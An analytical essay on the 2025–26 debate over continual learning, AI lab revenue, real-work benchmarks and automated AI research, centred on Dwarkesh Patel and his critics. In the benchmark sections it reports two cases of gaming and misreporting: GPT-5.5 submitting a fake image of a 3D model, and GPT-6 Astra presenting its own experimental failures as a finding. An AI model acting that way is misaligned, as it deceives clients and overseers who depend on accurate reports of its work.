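Amodei also disputes Patel's diagnosis. He told Patel that two kinds of learning that models already do may be enough for the country of geniuses, and that he was certain they were enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. The first is training, which gives a model broader knowledge than any person has. The second is in-context learning, which works like a weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job. Amodei said that a model can take in a million tokens at once, which a person would need days or weeks to read. If a job generated 30,000 tokens of text a day, a million tokens would cover nearly seven working weeks, and six months of work would take about four million.

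Amodei's main evidence was coding. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and that Claude Code's unfamiliarity with a company's code was not high on the list of complaints. Patel answered that few other jobs have a written record like a company's code to draw on. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a model that reads the files immediately learns what a new programmer might need six months to pick up. Both think the model does this by reading what is already written, so they disagree mainly about how much of other jobs is written down, or could be.

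Patel also asked where the productivity gains were, and mentioned an experiment in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei said the gains within Anthropic were unmistakable, but guessed that coding models sped up work by only 15% to 20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. By his account, AI already wrote 90% of the company's lines of code, but he called that "a very weak criterion" because an engineer's job also includes setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.

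In the interview, Amodei also answered Patel's point that the labs would not pay to teach models Excel if models could soon learn on the job. He said that such training was never meant to cover every skill. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough statistical regression. Amodei expects that as reinforcement learning covers a wider range of tasks, models will likewise pick up skills they weren't taught. He conceded a "genuine puzzle" in how much more data models need than people do, but guessed that it would not matter.

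If these methods fall short, Amodei saw a good chance that labs would solve continual learning itself within a year or two, perhaps just by giving models longer contexts. Patel objected that context lengths had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had changed much less since. Patel also said that people find models get worse as the context fills up. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Long contexts use a lot of memory on the chips, and a model trained only on short ones may do badly on long ones.

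History also partly supports him. Critics used to say that models could handle grammar but not meaning, and later that they could not reason, and models got past both limits. He compared the belief in such limits to vitalism, the 19th-century idea that living things are made of a different substance from everything else, when he spoke to Collison. Patel drew a different lesson from the same history. Hardly anyone talked about continual learning until models were good enough at other things for people to notice its absence, so solving it may expose another gap. Both readings can be true, and together they suggest steady progress with no obvious last obstacle.

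Amodei's forecasts were earlier than Patel's. He expected AI to do Patel's taxes in 2026 or 2027, where Patel had said 2028, and thought the 2025 models could attempt the job but would make too many mistakes. He gave roughly even odds that within one to three years there would be an AI video editor as good as a human with six months' experience, which Patel had forecast for 2032. The AI editor would study past episodes and the history of edits, read what viewers wrote online, and ask the staff questions. He thought the obstacle was that models could not yet use a computer reliably. Their scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months.

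Douglas had been more open about the difficulties when he and Bricken spoke to Patel in May 2025. He said there was no evidence that models could learn from as few examples as people do. He was confident that a model trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from Patel's podcast would become excellent at the work, but no product yet let users train a model this way. Ordinary feedback is also hard to interpret. When Claude got code 90% right, Douglas would copy what he needed and close the session, which a training system could easily mistake for failure.

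Douglas later predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) reports. The article also quotes Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on the subject and was much less hopeful. Liu said a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. Nobody had shown a system that could do this.

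### Automating jobs one task at a time

Bricken told Patel that his five-year forecast for white-collar work would hold without such a breakthrough, even if staff had to spoon-feed every task to the models. Douglas agreed, because collecting the right data on each job would cost very little compared with the salaries at stake. He thought an AI able to step into a white-collar job was very likely within two years and "almost overdetermined" within five.

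Patel asked whether this would mean a decade of building a special training environment for each small skill. He also expected longer tasks to slow training. Bricken replied that people break up long tasks and practice the hard parts, and that capable models could do the same. Douglas added that labs could run many attempts in parallel, and that the results of long tasks are often easy to judge, such as whether a website works and people like it.

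Whether the plan pays for itself depends on how many people do the same job. Automating the hypothetical technician's hundred small tasks would cost $2 million. If 10,000 technicians did those tasks for $60,000 a year each, the training would cost about as much as one day of their combined pay. If only five people in one laboratory did them, it would cost nearly seven years of their combined pay. Douglas and Bricken must assume that most white-collar work consists of tasks many people share, while Patel must assume that most of it differs from firm to firm. Total white-collar salaries can't show who is right, because they would be the same under either assumption.

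### Automated research as a shortcut

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, agreed with most of Patel's June essay. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, he said that, like Patel, he expected an AI that could do Patel's taxes around 2028. They disagreed about when AI would learn on the job. Patel gave even odds that it would by 2032, and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo reasoned that once AI can program better than the best humans, it will speed up AI research and then take it over entirely, so ideas that would otherwise have arrived in 2032 would arrive in 2028. In *AI 2027*, a lab first uses a clumsy solution, retraining its model every week, and then every day, on data from its work, until automated researchers find something better.

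Patel dismissed this shortcut as implausible in his December essay, but Ryan Greenblatt suggested in a comment how it might work. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need many more examples, but Greenblatt sees both as differences of degree that are already shrinking. Labs can also make up for slow learning with enormous amounts of practice, because once one model learns a skill, every copy can use it. He estimated the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, about three thousand times as many.

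Greenblatt therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. His timeline was no shorter than Patel's, and he thought "things going crazy" would become more likely than not around 2032. If he is also right that other weaknesses hold models back on most useful tasks, the labs could greatly increase their revenue without solving the problem Patel considers central.

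Research automation would also weaken the link between a lab's revenue and its models' abilities. A lab that uses its best models for its own research earns nothing directly from that work and cannot sell the computing power it uses. The lab could come close to Kokotajlo's takeoff while its revenue was still a small fraction of the world's wages.

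## Testing the points on which the two sides disagree

Patel and his critics made their main arguments between June 2025 and February 2026. Since then, sales figures, new models and direct tests of the models' work have provided evidence on four of the disputed points.

### How soon growth could close the gap

If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, as in Amodei's second exponential, the company would soon be selling at a scale comparable to wages. Going from $81 billion to $1 trillion means growing by a factor of 12.3, and the time this takes depends on the monthly growth rate:

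months needed = ln(12.3) ÷ ln(1 + monthly growth rate)

| Assumed pace | Per month | Per year | Anthropic reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 21% | 10× | after 13 months, in late 2027 |
| October 2026 alone | 14% | 4.8× | after 19 months, in mid-2028 |
| August to October 2026 | 7.6% | 2.4× | after 34 months, in August 2029 |

Anthropic's run rate grew by about 33% a month in the first seven months of 2026 and by 7.6% a month in the next three. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter and mentions claims that customer usage is lower in the third. October's figure fits this account. According to Ehsan, the company's prospectus warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. But a company selling shares has legal reasons to print such a warning even if it doesn't expect a slowdown, so the slowdown that has already happened is better evidence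 than the warning.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, forecasts $1 trillion in revenue across the labs by the end of 2027. He has a stake in Anthropic, so he benefits if other investors agree with him. To reach $1 trillion, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined $131 billion would have to grow about 16% a month for fourteen months, or slightly less if other labs contribute. That rate is twice Anthropic's recent pace, and OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October and November. The forecast is possible, but growth would have to return to something like its early 2026 pace.

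Amodei's expectation that the industry will earn trillions before 2030 is easier to meet. If Anthropic's sales keep growing 7.6% a month, they alone would reach a rate of $1.3 trillion a year by the end of 2029. Patel's December 2025 forecast of hundreds of billions by 2030 would then be too low. For his forecast to be right, the two labs' combined sales would have to grow less than about 5.5% a month on average. That could easily happen, since 7.6% a month for three years is a fourteenfold increase and growth has already slowed once. Even $1 trillion would be only 2% to 10% of what knowledge workers earn.

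### Whether revenue follows ability or adoption

Anthropic's prospectus shows that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models at most six months old, a figure that bears directly on slow adoption. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, concludes from this that new models seem to set off growth. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, dates the figure to the third quarter of 2026.

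Most of the revenue comes from models less than six months old. If firms usually needed years to put a model to use, most of it would come from older models. This also seems to weaken Mowshowitz's idea that firms hold back while models are improving so fast, at least for firms that already pay.

But the figure does not distinguish new customers from old ones. The slow steps that Amodei described, such as legal and security reviews, mostly happen before a firm first buys from a lab. Once the firm is a customer, moving to a newer model can be as simple as changing a name in a settings file. Suppose every bank took three years to approve Anthropic as a supplier and then always used the latest model. Nearly all the revenue from banks would come from new models, even though adoption had been very slow. To separate the time firms take to become customers from the time they take to switch models,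 one would need to know how long each customer took to start buying.

The count of large customers helps a little in separating new adoption from heavier use. According to Ehsan, the number paying Anthropic $100,000 or more rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in a year. This twelvefold increase is about the same as the increase in quarterly revenue, so growth did not come mainly from a few big customers spending more. Some of these firms were probably small customers already, so this count also mixes new adoption with heavier use.

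There is some evidence that ability matters to buyers. Kedrosky reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage and can cut their spending as soon as a model disappoints them. This worries him, and he describes a "rapid race against churn" in which Anthropic must keep replacing its products. Mowshowitz connects the weak third quarter with disappointing models, but also with problems over how long Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use Fable, its most expensive widely available model. A law firm could turn down Fable because of how long its data is kept, even if it thought the model's work was excellent.

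Revenue also depends on how much computing power a lab can get. According to the filing quoted in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Anthropic still bought $5 billion of it in the third quarter, equal to nearly 30% of its revenue. This suggests that the company had more work than its long-term capacity could handle, though some of that work may have been its own research. A lab in that position would sell more if it had more chips, even if its models stayed the same.

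Nolan reports that price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, so lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown.

At the same time, many potential customers still find the best models too expensive. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. It costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At those prices, a job that required reading two million tokens and writing 200,000 would cost $24. A company might pay that to have a contract reviewed, but not to have an inbox sorted. A price cut would bring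 in work like inbox sorting without any change in what the model can do.

Coding remains the largest complication because both explanations predict that it will sell best. Programmers adopt tools early, and models are unusually good at programming. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, credit Claude Code with making Anthropic the clear winner at making money from AI models. (This Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.)

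However, the size of the coding market does suggest a limit on the labs' revenue growth. Dwarkesh Patel puts information technology at 1% of the economy, and well-scoped coding at a small fraction of that. If he means the world economy, 1% is a little over $1 trillion a year. His figure is offhand and probably low, but the labs could hardly earn that much from programming alone. Sales to other professions over the next two years should therefore be much more informative than another year of coding revenue.

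### Continual learning and direct tests of work

Anthropic's run rate rose about ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. That increase would support Patel's diagnosis if continual learning had arrived during that time, but in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel describes it as still to come and names no product that has it. Models still rely on written notes from earlier sessions. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post from the same year, argues that methods for updating a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) may be closer than people assume.

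Revenue grew ninefold even though the models lacked continual learning. The sales figures are still consistent with Patel's view that models need it to earn the other 99% of the wage bill.

In his August essay, Patel also argues that revenue might jump after continual learning arrives, even if the models became only slightly more useful. He can currently start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code, so the labs have to compete on price. A model that had spent months learning about a company would be harder to replace, because a new one would have to start from scratch. Its maker could charge much more, and some of the extra revenue would reflect customers' dependence on one supplier.

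He expects big organizations to benefit most, because a lab keeps its costs down by handling thousands of requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use the chips efficiently. A large company could generate that much traffic for its own version of a model. A personal version used by one person might use computing power more than a hundred times less efficiently, unless the lab could store what the model had learned in a small add-on.

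Tests that give models real work are a better guide to what they lack. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers on the website Upwork. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains the design. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Human reviewers then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

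| Date | Best agent's model or name | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The newest result, from a comparison by Anthropic, is about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the progress comes from changes to the testing setup rather than from better models. By July the testers had added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models.

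An AI lab can earn much less for a job than a freelancer was paid for it. The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000, or about $600 each. If an agent did a $600 project for $150, the client would save $450 and the lab would receive at most a quarter of what the freelancer had earned.

The index also suggests that continual learning is not the only important gap. Freelance projects come with a brief and are mostly self-contained, so long experience with a client should matter less than in an office job. Yet the best agent fails on nearly 60% of them. In one project, according to 新智元, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the model. Better memory would not have prevented that. Greenblatt's view that other weaknesses hold models back on most useful tasks seems right for these projects, although a person who spends 29 hours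 on one also learns a good deal while doing it.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. It grades the results against the standard it sets for staff, and 100% means it could comfortably hand the task to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65% in the October round. GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low while running an experiment, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

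The chart failure is more relevant to Patel's theory than the faulty experiment, which looks more like bad judgment. The model failed to learn from examples it still had in front of it, so it had not forgotten them. This fits his complaint about memory loss between sessions less well than it fits a broader version, that models learn poorly from a few examples.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the leading score had risen to about 82% by November. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

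A model that scores 82% would not necessarily let Epoch do without 82% of its staff, because someone still has to find and repair the model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI's economic impact lags behind its test scores. Labor savings can come suddenly once a model does a task well enough. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Revenue could therefore stay low while models improve a lot, then rise quickly when they become good enough at many tasks at about the same time.

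Some users are more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. He says this definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve. His assessment is therefore compatible with Epoch's results and with Patel's view that models cannot yet replace workers.

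### Automating AI research first

Patel changed his mind most about whether AI must learn ordinary jobs before it can take over AI research. In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called it "super implausible" that AI would take over AI research first, but he accepts this in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects this to lead to AI that is at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

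AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities.

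He thinks this limitation will matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and they often value a proof for the ideas it leads to. A lab mainly wants a model that trains more cheaply or performs better, even if no one can explain why it does. Patel mentions an argument by Sholto Douglas that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before it was published in 2017. Researchers already knew about attention, one of its main parts. If many advances are like this, a system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could find them. The example benefits from hindsight, though, because it is much easier to see which ideas to combine after someone has done it.

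Research at the labs is already speeding up. Patel cites METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

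Cindy Wu argued that the hardest part is defining good measures of progress and building the data to train on. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that labs already have useful measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also describes a study he funded that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and most of the improvement came from filtering and from generating artificial text. AI researchers can do both without being experts in medicine or law.

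That study, which used perhaps as much as $100,000 of computing power, also shows a weakness in the comparison with mathematics. A computer can check a finished proof with certainty using little computing power, but testing a training method takes experiments, and a method that works on a small model may not help a large one. An automated researcher could therefore have many good ideas but too few chips to test them.

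Patel still says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". But he now expects narrow progress in AI research to produce as much improvement in one year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years. He expects the resulting models to be able to learn as people do. This is close to the order of events that Kokotajlo defended against him in 2025, and it means Patel can hold the same view of current models while expecting a much shorter delay than he used to infer from it.

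Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed the same question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly". He thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it surpasses every human expert, is more likely than not before 2029.

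Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an explosion at 10% to 20% over the next three years. His main doubt is whether better AI can keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. An explosion would require those improvements to continue through many rounds and produce about ten years of progress in six months, which is twenty times the normal speed. METR found a doubling of speed at Anthropic. One would expect a doubling early in an explosion, but also if the gains were about to run out.

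Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025, he expected AI to take until about 2045 just to do everything a remote worker does. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.
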